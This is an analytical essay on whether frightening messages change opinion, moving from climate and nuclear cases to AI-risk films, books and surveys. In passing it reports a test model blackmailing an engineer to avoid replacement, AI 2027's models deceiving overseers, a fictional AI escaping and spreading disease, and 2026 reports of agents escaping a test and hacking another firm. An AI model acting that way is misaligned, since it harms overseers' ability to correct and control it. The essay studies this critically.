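The 12.1% is probably a difference in percentage points, like the figures for belief. If so, the message made about one extra person in eight willing to share. Willingness rose even among people who did not believe in climate change.

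The gloomy message and three other interventions reduced tree planting, and these four took the longest to complete. People with limited time for a survey have less left for the task after a long message. When the researchers adjusted for time, some negative effects remained, while five other interventions, but not the gloomy message, appeared to increase tree planting. The analysis was exploratory, and people who take longer over a message may differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from lack of time.

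They also suggested that the message could have made planting a few trees seem futile. Both explanations fit the reasoning behind Ruth's evening at the freeze meeting. A message that takes up people's time makes it harder for them to act, and one that makes the problem look hopeless leads them to expect their actions to make less difference. Either effect can outweigh a greater sense of the harm.

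The task was also better at detecting a fall in effort than a rise, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages and the gloomy message could not have made people like them do more. The researchers also excluded 29% of those who finished the survey, including people who failed a practice round of the task. If the practice round came after the messages, a message could have affected who remained in the sample. The evidence that gloom increases easy actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discourages demanding ones. A repeat that measured donations would be a better test, because donating doesn't compete with the message for time.

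Giving people something personal to do is not always enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports another tournament of climate messages, in which feedback on people's own carbon footprints failed to change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote it. A footprint calculator shows people what they are responsible for, but it does not necessarily convince them that changing it will make a difference.

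### Apocalypse fatigue

Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, founders of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, popularised the phrase "apocalypse fatigue" in a 2009 essay. According to the institute's summary, *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), they argued that visions of climate disaster had "led many Americans to question the science" instead of creating demand for action. Others have used similar phrases for different complaints. In Big Think's *Science and Yale Environment 360 on Climate Fatigue*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke suggests that loud alarms make people tune out. Sandman and Valenti worried about numbness. People can stop believing, stop paying attention or stop feeling anything, and one of these can happen without the others.

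Attention fades after a single event, as the website traffic did within three weeks of *The Day After Tomorrow*, but fatigue would mean that a second warning gets less response than the first. Three small experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared single with repeated exposure to a frightening message. The effect was lower after repetition in all three, falling from 0.37 to 0.10 in Horowitz's, from 0.22 to −0.10 in Kirscht and Haefner's, and from −0.99 to −1.23 in Skilbeck and colleagues'. The pooled drop is about 0.27, but its standard error is about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance.

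Attention to a danger might also fade because a new one displaces it. Some researchers think people have a "finite pool of worry". The Covid-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about the pandemic tended to worry more about the climate too, although attention to the climate did fall. The limit seems to be on attention rather than worry. In 1969, when Gallup asked for the country's most important problems, Vietnam displaced the bomb in people's answers. Such a question makes people choose among problems, so it can't show whether they privately worry less about the ones they leave out.

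There is less evidence that people go numb. In two more experiments from the same collection, frightening messages worked less well on anxious people than on less anxious people. The effects were −0.68 for the more anxious and −0.14 for the less anxious in Janis and Feshbach's experiment, and −0.14 and 0.30 in Wheatley and Oshikawa's. This fits Sandman and Valenti's warning about audiences who are already afraid, but either gap could be due to chance, and general anxiety is not the same as years of dread about one danger. Other findings count against numbing. The year of publication made no clear difference to how well frightening messages worked, and the gloomy climate message still prompted people to share after decades of warnings. A direct test would follow the same people for years and measure how strongly they react to each new warning, which is much harder than a one-day experiment.

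Nordhaus and Shellenberger's own claim was about belief. They based it on polls cited in their essay *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), reprinted by Common Dreams. Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 56%, and the share who thought humans were causing it fell from 47% to 36%.

Apocalyptic messages are only one possible cause of the decline. During those eighteen months the United States had a financial crisis and a change of president, and Congress took up a climate bill that divided the parties. The essay attributed only part of the decline to fatigue. Displaced worry is a poor explanation too, because losing a job might make someone think less about the climate but gives them no reason to think the planet has stopped warming. By 2012 Pew's figure had recovered to about two-thirds, although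 the warnings continued.

*The Long Death of Environmentalism*, a speech by Shellenberger and Nordhaus, similarly argued that Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had backfired, because more Americans thought news of global warming was exaggerated after it came out. That comparison has no control group, and the film appeared in 2006, two years before the steep fall in belief began. Elsewhere Nordhaus and Shellenberger wrote that more than a decade of research suggested that fear-based climate appeals produce denial, fatalism and polarisation. The 63-country experiment supports them on polarisation, since the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted the problem. It doesn't support them on denial, because no intervention lowered average belief. However, a message lasting a few minutes can't reproduce the effect of years of warnings.

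None of this evidence concerns a predicted end that failed to arrive, because no deadline for climate disaster expired in 2008 or 2009. The nuclear case is closer. Many Americans expected a war in the early 1980s, no war came, and the expectation faded. That may have been reasonable. Suppose that in 1981 Ruth thinks it equally likely that the risk of nuclear war is 10% a year or 1% a year. Five years without a war have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if the risk is high and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 if it is low. By 1986 she should put the chance that the risk is high at

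0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) ≈ 0.38

down from 0.5. She has drawn a sensible conclusion from five years of peace, and a pollster who found her less worried than before could easily mistake it for fatigue.

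## The call for a "Day After" for AI, and the films and stories made since 2023

The best-known advocates of a *Day After* for AI are Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin. They founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that first campaigned against the harms of social media, and Harris was the main figure in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification that people inside AI companies called him and Raskin in January 2023 to warn of a sudden jump in what the systems could do. The two interviewed about a hundred people in the field and put together a talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which they gave to influential audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

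### What *The A.I. Dilemma* asked for

The Singju Post has a transcript of the version Harris and Raskin gave shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They set aside the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI becomes smarter than humans and destroys them, although Raskin called it "a significant and real concern". They spoke mostly about nearer harms, such as scams, automated hacking and chatbots that compete to become people's closest confidants. But they also said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would die out because they could not control AI. That figure comes from a 2022 survey question that also covered a permanent loss of human power, and only 162 researchers answered it.

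They wanted companies to slow the public release of new models while research continued, and Harris compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground. But the public lost interest in nuclear testing when it moved underground, even though it continued. If companies delayed only their releases, the public could likewise lose sight of powerful systems still in development.

They also called for a televised discussion among the heads of the AI companies, safety experts and civic figures, modeled on the live panel that ABC broadcast after *The Day After*. Harris presented that panel as an example of democratic debate, and in part it was, since it included critics of the arms race such as Carl Sagan. But it also gave the administration a chance to defend its policy, and a panel with AI executives would give their companies a similar chance.

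### The argument and the historical record

By 2026 Harris was asking for more. In an interview with Shapira, in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, he said that people should no longer see a pause in AI development as extreme. His case for a film, which Raskin shares, comes down to four premises:

1. People who watch the same film learn about a danger and also learn that others know about it.
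2. That shared knowledge creates pressure to change course.
3. *The Day After* had this effect on the public and on Reagan.
4. A film can show people the danger of AI in the same way.

Harris says a shared viewing creates "common knowledge". In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, he describes someone who worries about AI but feels alone because their family talks only about how useful it is. Research by the political scientist Michael Chwe supports the idea that a big audience matters in itself. He found that advertisers of products people use socially paid more per viewer for popular programmes, presumably because viewers of those programmes know that many others are watching.

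The freeze movement gives less support to the second premise. After the polls, the New York march and the referendums, Americans who wanted a freeze must have known that many others agreed, but the Senate set the proposal aside.

The third premise is mostly wrong about the public. People worried more for a few weeks but kept their views on arms policy. It is unproven about Reagan, because we can't trace any of his weapons decisions to the film. Harris himself says the film wasn't a "magic bullet". The retellings in that podcast, the 2023 talk and an interview with Sam Harris (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026) also contain several small errors.

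| In the retelling | In the record |
|---|---|
| The film was the most-watched television event in history | The last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* had drawn more viewers that year |
| ABC showed it on a Tuesday | ABC showed it on a Sunday |
| Reagan watched it at the White House | He watched it at Camp David |
| Reagan wrote that he was depressed for several weeks | His diary says "greatly depressed" and gives no length of time |
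| Reagan wrote that the country must do all it could to prevent nuclear war | The same sentence says it must do all it can "to have a deterrent" |
| The film crystallised a mass movement | The movement's largest march came 17 months earlier |
| The White House credited the film in a note to its director | Nicholas Meyer denied this in 2010 |
| The head of the Defense Department was on the panel | Shultz was secretary of state, and Robert McNamara was a former defence secretary |

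Most of these hardly affect the argument. The missing deterrent does, because without it Reagan's diary reads like a conversion.

### Would shared fear stop a race?

Harris thinks the competition between AI companies, and between countries, causes most of the other harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he argues that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing becomes greater than the fear of losing to a rival.

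In this example, two companies can each race or pause. A company gains 20 by winning alone and loses 20 by falling behind, and if both race, these average out to zero. If one or both race, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that does harm *H* to everyone. The figures below are one company's expected payoffs.

| This company | Its rival | If *H* = 100 | If *H* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Pauses | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
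| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | −10 | −30 |
| Pauses | Races | −20 − 10 = −30 | −20 − 30 = −50 |

When the harm, *H*, is 100, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does. When *H* is 300, it does better to pause if the rival pauses, so an agreement between them could hold. Pausing becomes the better response to a pause when 0.1 × *H* exceeds 20, which is Harris's condition. But if the rival races, racing is still better by 20, however large *H* is, because the catastrophe threatens both companies either way. Each company therefore needs to believe that the other will pause before it will pause itself, which is why common knowledge matters to the argument.

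Knowing that the other side is also afraid matters most among the people who run the companies and governments. A film for the general public could reach them indirectly, if voters demanded a law binding every company, but it would not show an executive in California what an executive in Beijing was afraid of. Reagan came to think that Soviet leaders might be afraid because of intelligence reports, not a film.

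### *The AI Doc*

Harris says that *The Day After* inspired *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether this is a good time to have a child. The first group terrifies him, so his wife, Caroline Lindy, tells him to go and find hope. A second group promises cures and abundance. He then learns that the benefits and dangers come from the same technology, and questions the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who do not reassure him. One anecdote that leaves him speechless is about a model that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. This happened in a test that Anthropic staged with a fictional company and a fictional affair.

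The film took almost three years to make. According to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), the producer Ted Tremper first emailed more than 80 industry leaders and got six replies. The team eventually filmed more than 40 people. Like ABC in 1983, the producers wanted to keep politics out of the film. Unlike *The Day After*, the documentary ends by telling viewers what they can do. Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* lists five forms of action, and the Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide, seven policy principles and a movement to join. According to the evidence on fear messages, this is an improvement if viewers believe the actions would work.

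Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026, took $646,020 that weekend, and made $1,271,825 in two weeks. At $10 a ticket, that is about 80 people per cinema over the opening weekend and 127,000 people over the two weeks. Even by the lower estimate of its audience, *The Day After* had more than 600 times as many viewers.

The weak market for documentaries doesn't fully explain the low earnings of *The AI Doc*. The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026) reports that a three-hour documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, made just over $15 million in its opening weekend on 855 screens. That is more than 20 times what *The AI Doc* made on a similar number of screens. People will still pay to see a documentary about a crime they have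 followed in the news.

*The AI Doc* had a second chance to reach viewers when it came to Peacock in May and Netflix on 15 September. On the day of the Netflix release, the Center for Humane Technology wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently and called for "massive public pressure". That is the number of people who could watch the film, and many of them never will.

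Reviewers mostly liked the film. In June, Apple TV's page *The AI Doc* (2026) listed 49 favourable reviews out of 56. But reviewers took different messages from it. Reality TV World thought that it allayed the most extreme fears, while Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the pessimists more realistic than the "cheerleaders". ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called its balance frustrating on the surface but a fair reflection of the uncertainty. On the conservative site RedState, Becker's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) called it an "AI doomer doc" and linked its arrival on Netflix to a Senate bill for an AI "kill switch". If critics disagree this much about the film's message, ordinary viewers probably will too, in which case seeing the same film would not lead them to the shared conclusion that Harris wants.

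The effect of the Netflix release is also hard to measure, because people had other reasons to become more worried about AI that month. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) points out that AI systems had recently broken out of test environments and that heads of leading companies had called for a slower pace.

### Why AI is harder to film than nuclear war

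Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, says nuclear war has "one basic worst case scenario" that a film can show, whereas AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". The 1983 film-makers could also rely on evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI takeover has happened, so a film has to invent one or show people talking about it.

A film about an AI disaster could change viewers' beliefs more than *The Day After* could, because most viewers in 1983 already expected the worst of a nuclear war, while many people have no settled picture of what an AI disaster would be like. Its makers would still have to persuade viewers that the danger is real, which ABC did not have to do.

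The audience has also split up. Streaming can match the reach of a 1983 broadcast but creates much less common knowledge. What's on Netflix's *Most Watched New Netflix Movies of 2026 So Far* (2026) ranks *War Machine* first among the year's English-language Netflix films, with 112 million views in its first 28 days. That rivals the total for *The Day After*, but the views were spread around the world and over four weeks, so someone who had just finished the film could not assume that their colleagues had seen it too.

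Unlike the nuclear weapons of 1983, AI is a product that people like using. Harris estimates that it feels beneficial to most people 99% of the time, and says they look at the blinking cursor in a chatbot and wonder how it could go rogue. He also admits that people who hear the whole list of risks feel overwhelmed and shut down. Sandman and Valenti said something similar about the antinuclear movement in 1986.

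Finally, AI takeover was already a subject of entertainment. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war. A co-host of StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* credits the director James Cameron with making people think about AI as they do, and ScreenAnarchy's critic brings up Skynet even when reviewing a documentary. This familiarity makes the danger easy to explain but also easy to dismiss as science fiction.

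### Takeover stories since 2023

The most influential written story is probably *AI 2027*, which a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in April 2025. It tells, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until its models are deceiving the people who oversee them. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its models so that people can check their reasoning, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* says that it is not recommending the second ending.

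Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and videos retelling it drew millions of views on YouTube. A physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the forecasting model behind it produced rapid progress almost regardless of the data. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in the story one AI grows vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. People who know only the title may also treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the story was wrong.

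Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more definite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its makers, gathers money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease. They want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, with governments prepared to destroy data centres that break it. The book made the *New York Times* bestseller list, though a book can do that with several thousand sales in a week. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also worries about AI takeover, thought it relied too much on an analogy with evolution and on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly.

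This book comes closest to avoiding the weakness of *The Day After*, because its story and its remedy fit together. If such a system would kill everyone no matter which company built it, building it before China does is no help. But the argument depends on readers accepting that this outcome is nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may still prefer that their own country builds it first.

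The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, released the short film *Artificial Escalation* in 2023. In it, American and Chinese commanders hand decisions to AI systems during a crisis over Taiwan and can't stop the war that follows. The remedy, keeping AI out of nuclear command, is narrow and clear. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024), which won a contest run by the same institute, is a short comedy about Kwan's difficulty. Its characters are television writers who want a superintelligent villain but find that every plot in which humans win seems implausible.

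Studio thrillers reach far more people but don't encourage them to do anything about AI. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) took about $570 million worldwide, or some 57 million tickets at $10 each. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which Tom Cruise's character tries to stop. By contrast, *The Creator*, from the same year, is meant to make its audience sympathise with the AIs that the American military is hunting.

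### President Biden and the Entity

The best-known claim that one of these films influenced a leader is about President Biden. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. That month Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

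Reed's wording allows that Biden was already worried about AI, and the dates show that he was. The White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May, and Biden had met AI experts in June, before the film opened on 12 July. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how little recorded speech it takes to clone a voice. Fake images and voice cloning are closer than the film's submarine plot to some of what the order covered, such as labelling AI-generated content. The film may have added to Biden's interest, but nobody has shown that it changed any part of the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

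A better precedent is *WarGames*, a 1983 thriller in which a teenager hacks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes, told StarTalk that Reagan saw it at Camp David on its opening weekend and asked his generals the next week whether such a thing could happen. They investigated and told him it could. Lasker and Parkes benefit from the story, but the journalist Fred Kaplan gives much the same account. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. He had come away from *WarGames* with a factual question that his staff could investigate, and their answer gave him a specific problem to fix.

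## What has been measured about AI catastrophe stories

The claims that films influenced Biden and Reagan depend on the recollections of a few people. For ordinary audiences there are experiments and polls, but hardly any concern a film. No survey has come to light that questioned people before and after they watched *The AI Doc* or read *AI 2027*, so Schofield and Pavelchak's 1983 study seems to have no counterpart for AI. Researchers have instead tested shorter material, such as headlines, articles, slogans and a lecture, and have usually asked for people's reactions immediately.

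### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI catastrophe, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to match the *New York Times*.

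The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines on people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
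| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, you would expect three or four to pass the usual one-in-twenty significance test by luck.

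A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest stay where they were. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. The only fall came in May, and it did not recur in June. Most of the other changes were small rises, perhaps because bad news about AI had made people slightly warier of it in general.

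This is good evidence against distraction in individuals, but critics also worry that governments and funders will be distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A survey respondent can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. Research on climate change and the pandemic similarly suggested that attention is limited even when worry is not.

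Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, and they gave existential risks about the same score as present harms. This is odd, because someone who took human extinction literally would presumably rate it far above biased software. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room at the top, or perhaps the word "catastrophe" did not bring anything definite to mind.

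### Estimates of the danger

The earliest tests of AI extinction warnings came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes a 2023 test in which the group questioned Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a news article or video about AI and extinction. In a second test, *AI x risk in the news*, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after, and also considered how they would vote on a moratorium. Even short items raised awareness. A CNN video, mostly an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat, did well, while a CNBC article mostly about the physicist Stephen Hawking had unremarkable effects, so fame did not explain the difference.

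Both tests gave everyone the same treatment, with no control group. Someone who answers questions about AI and extinction, watches a video on the subject and then answers the same questions again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Several later studies share this weakness.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies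 went on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

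Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because 29 people raised their estimate and only six lowered it. However, anonymous respondents may have wanted to be agreeable after an hour with the author, and Soares helped write the study. The comparison also leaves out the 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left unimpressed. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have said they had known "a little" because the talk had shown them how much they didn't know. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

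The audience was also unusual because its members already put the chance of disaster at 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although that question did not tell them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. The audience resembled the activists who organised viewing parties for *The Day After* more than the families who left their televisions on.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied more ordinary readers. Between January and May 2026 they paid Americans to read a packet of articles about AI and compared their views before and after. Most packets contained neutral explainers. The "Doomsday" packet, which 97 people read attentively enough to be counted, contained excerpts from three published pieces on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's potential power with that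 of nuclear weapons.

The study measured evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if people's views changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 on whether AI is good or bad for society, so readers almost certainly left with a worse opinion of AI. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they agreed more afterward that humans could lose control of AI. The study had 97 participants, which may have been too few to detect a moderate change.

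Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each neutral packet, one of which described AI in human terms, with phrases about how it thinks and makes decisions. Readers of the two versions changed their views about equally, so campaigners and critics who argue over whether such language misleads the public may be overrating its immediate effect.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Opponents of autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and defenders of the weapons accuse these opponents of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an earlier experiment, published in 2018, with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. According to their summary for Good Authority, people were no more opposed to the weapons when the question called them killer robots. Half the sample was first asked which science fiction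 films and series they had seen, and this reminder made no difference on average either.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, particularly if they had just been thinking about it. Young and Carpenter concluded that such stories influence devoted fans but have no measurable effect on other people. The influence on fans is uncertain because they chose what to watch, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines turn on us.

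The experiment shows that one more mention of killer robots does nothing, but it can't show what forty years of such films have done. In a 2016 survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of people had seen none of a list of AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If these stories had already made most Americans wary of intelligent machines, a reminder in a questionnaire would add little, and the experiment would have produced the same result.

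Arguments about need had more effect on support for autonomous weapons than labels did. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz explains that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary.

### How often people think of AI

The best evidence on salience is a series of small surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory. It asked roughly 300 Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, published no later than February 2026.

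The standard error of the difference between the last two figures is about 3.2 points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, which is a little surprising because that period includes May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Otto calls his method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 24%. He recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may have become more aware of AI than other Americans because so many recent studies are about it.

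Asking people about extinction from AI brings up the idea for them. When the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and asked about important problems in general, people ranked AI low, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Miller and Quarles found a similar gap between answers to the two kinds of question among viewers of *The Day After* in Knoxville.

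### Whether anything can be done

No known study has directly measured whether AI warnings change people's sense of efficacy. The nearest result is from the Doomsday packet, which apparently left readers less confident that testing AI systems can prevent harm (a Bayes factor of about 37). This result is less certain than the one on society, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The 718 readers of the neutral packets answered the same two sets, so comparing the groups would show whether the Doomsday packet itself lowered confidence.

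If the fall is real, a frightening message could weaken support for a moderate remedy. Suppose a voter thinks compulsory testing would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 5%, and puts the harm at 100. The law is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 to him. After reading the packet, he puts the harm at 150 but thinks testing would only cut the chance to 8%, so the law is now worth 0.02 × 150 = 3. If he expects a treaty to cut the chance to 2% both before and after reading, its value to him rises from 8 to 12. The same articles could help people who want to halt AI development and hurt people who want to regulate it.

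To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive a warning alone, a warning with a remedy, or neither. Health researchers have often done this, but no such experiment on AI takeover has turned up. In October 2026 Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remark is only an anecdote, but it fits Witte's model of how people respond when they have heard about a threat but not a remedy.

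### Intentions and support for policy

Campaigners ran the most direct test of which AI messages might move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

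Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the test measured only which messages people preferred. One of the six themes had to come last, and a message in last place may still persuade people. Each theme's score also depended on just three sentences. Without one unpopular line about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

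In the headline experiments, readers came to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is evidence that people don't dismiss extinction warnings altogether. Read more cautiously, the two studies together suggest that these warnings raise people's estimate of the danger, but that jobs and children seem better reasons to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article focuses on the question of distraction.

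Schofield and Pavelchak found no change in policy preferences from *The Day After*. Trippenbach and colleagues cite their work on the film, but say that it changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, and that it could do so because people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The explanation is reasonable, but the change mostly did not happen.

A pilot by Noah Wilson seems much more encouraging for campaigners. Participants spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation of AI. But Wilson asked people to report their own change, and someone who has just read a warning may feel that "no" is a rude or inattentive answer. The 79% also includes people whose concern rose only slightly, and only 21% said they were much more concerned.

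Policy support is easier to find among people who already know about the danger, but it is harder to interpret. Otto reports that people who named AI as an extinction risk often favoured strong measures such as a government-mandated pause. At the Harvard event, the share of people who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people can agree with that and still oppose every law available to address the risk.

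None of these researchers reported questioning people again weeks later. The tension from *The Day After* had mostly gone after three days among the viewers who answered again, so an effect measured ten minutes after reading an article could be much larger than the effect a few days later.

### Did the events of 2026 change opinion more?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. By late September an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, heads of the leading companies had called for slower AI development, and OpenAI had paused some of its training. If real events move opinion more than films do, the effect should be visible in these months.

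Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans the same question about AI's impact on society since March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought the impact was negative in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.9 points, so the three-point rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosure, so without the spring figures we can't tell whether opinion jumped in July.

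Opinion of AI was already worsening before these incidents. By March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, well up on the year before, according to Vesti.bg's *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората*. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reports that in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of respondents worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people would use it to cause political chaos. The 2025 poll asked different questions from those asked in 2026, so its results show that concern was already high but not how fast it grew.

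A rough calculation suggests why news is more likely than a film to move a national poll. The change in the national figure is the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among them. The cinema audience of *The AI Doc* was about 127,000, or 0.05% of American adults, so even if every viewer had changed their answer, a poll would have moved by less than a tenth of a point. If 10 million American adults watched the film on Netflix in its first five days and one in ten changed their answer, the national figure would move by about 0.4 points. In the September poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. If one in twenty of them changed their answer because of that news, the figure would move by about 3.5 points.

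The shares of changed answers are invented, and the dates make it impossible to check them with these polls. The film reached Netflix on 15 September, a few days after the calls for a slowdown. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended five days after the film's release, and CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 people between 16 and 18 September. Someone who watched the film that week had probably also seen the headlines, and may have chosen the film because of them. The headlines would also seem more alarming to someone who had just heard experts explain how AI might escape control. Neither poll report separates viewers from non-viewers.

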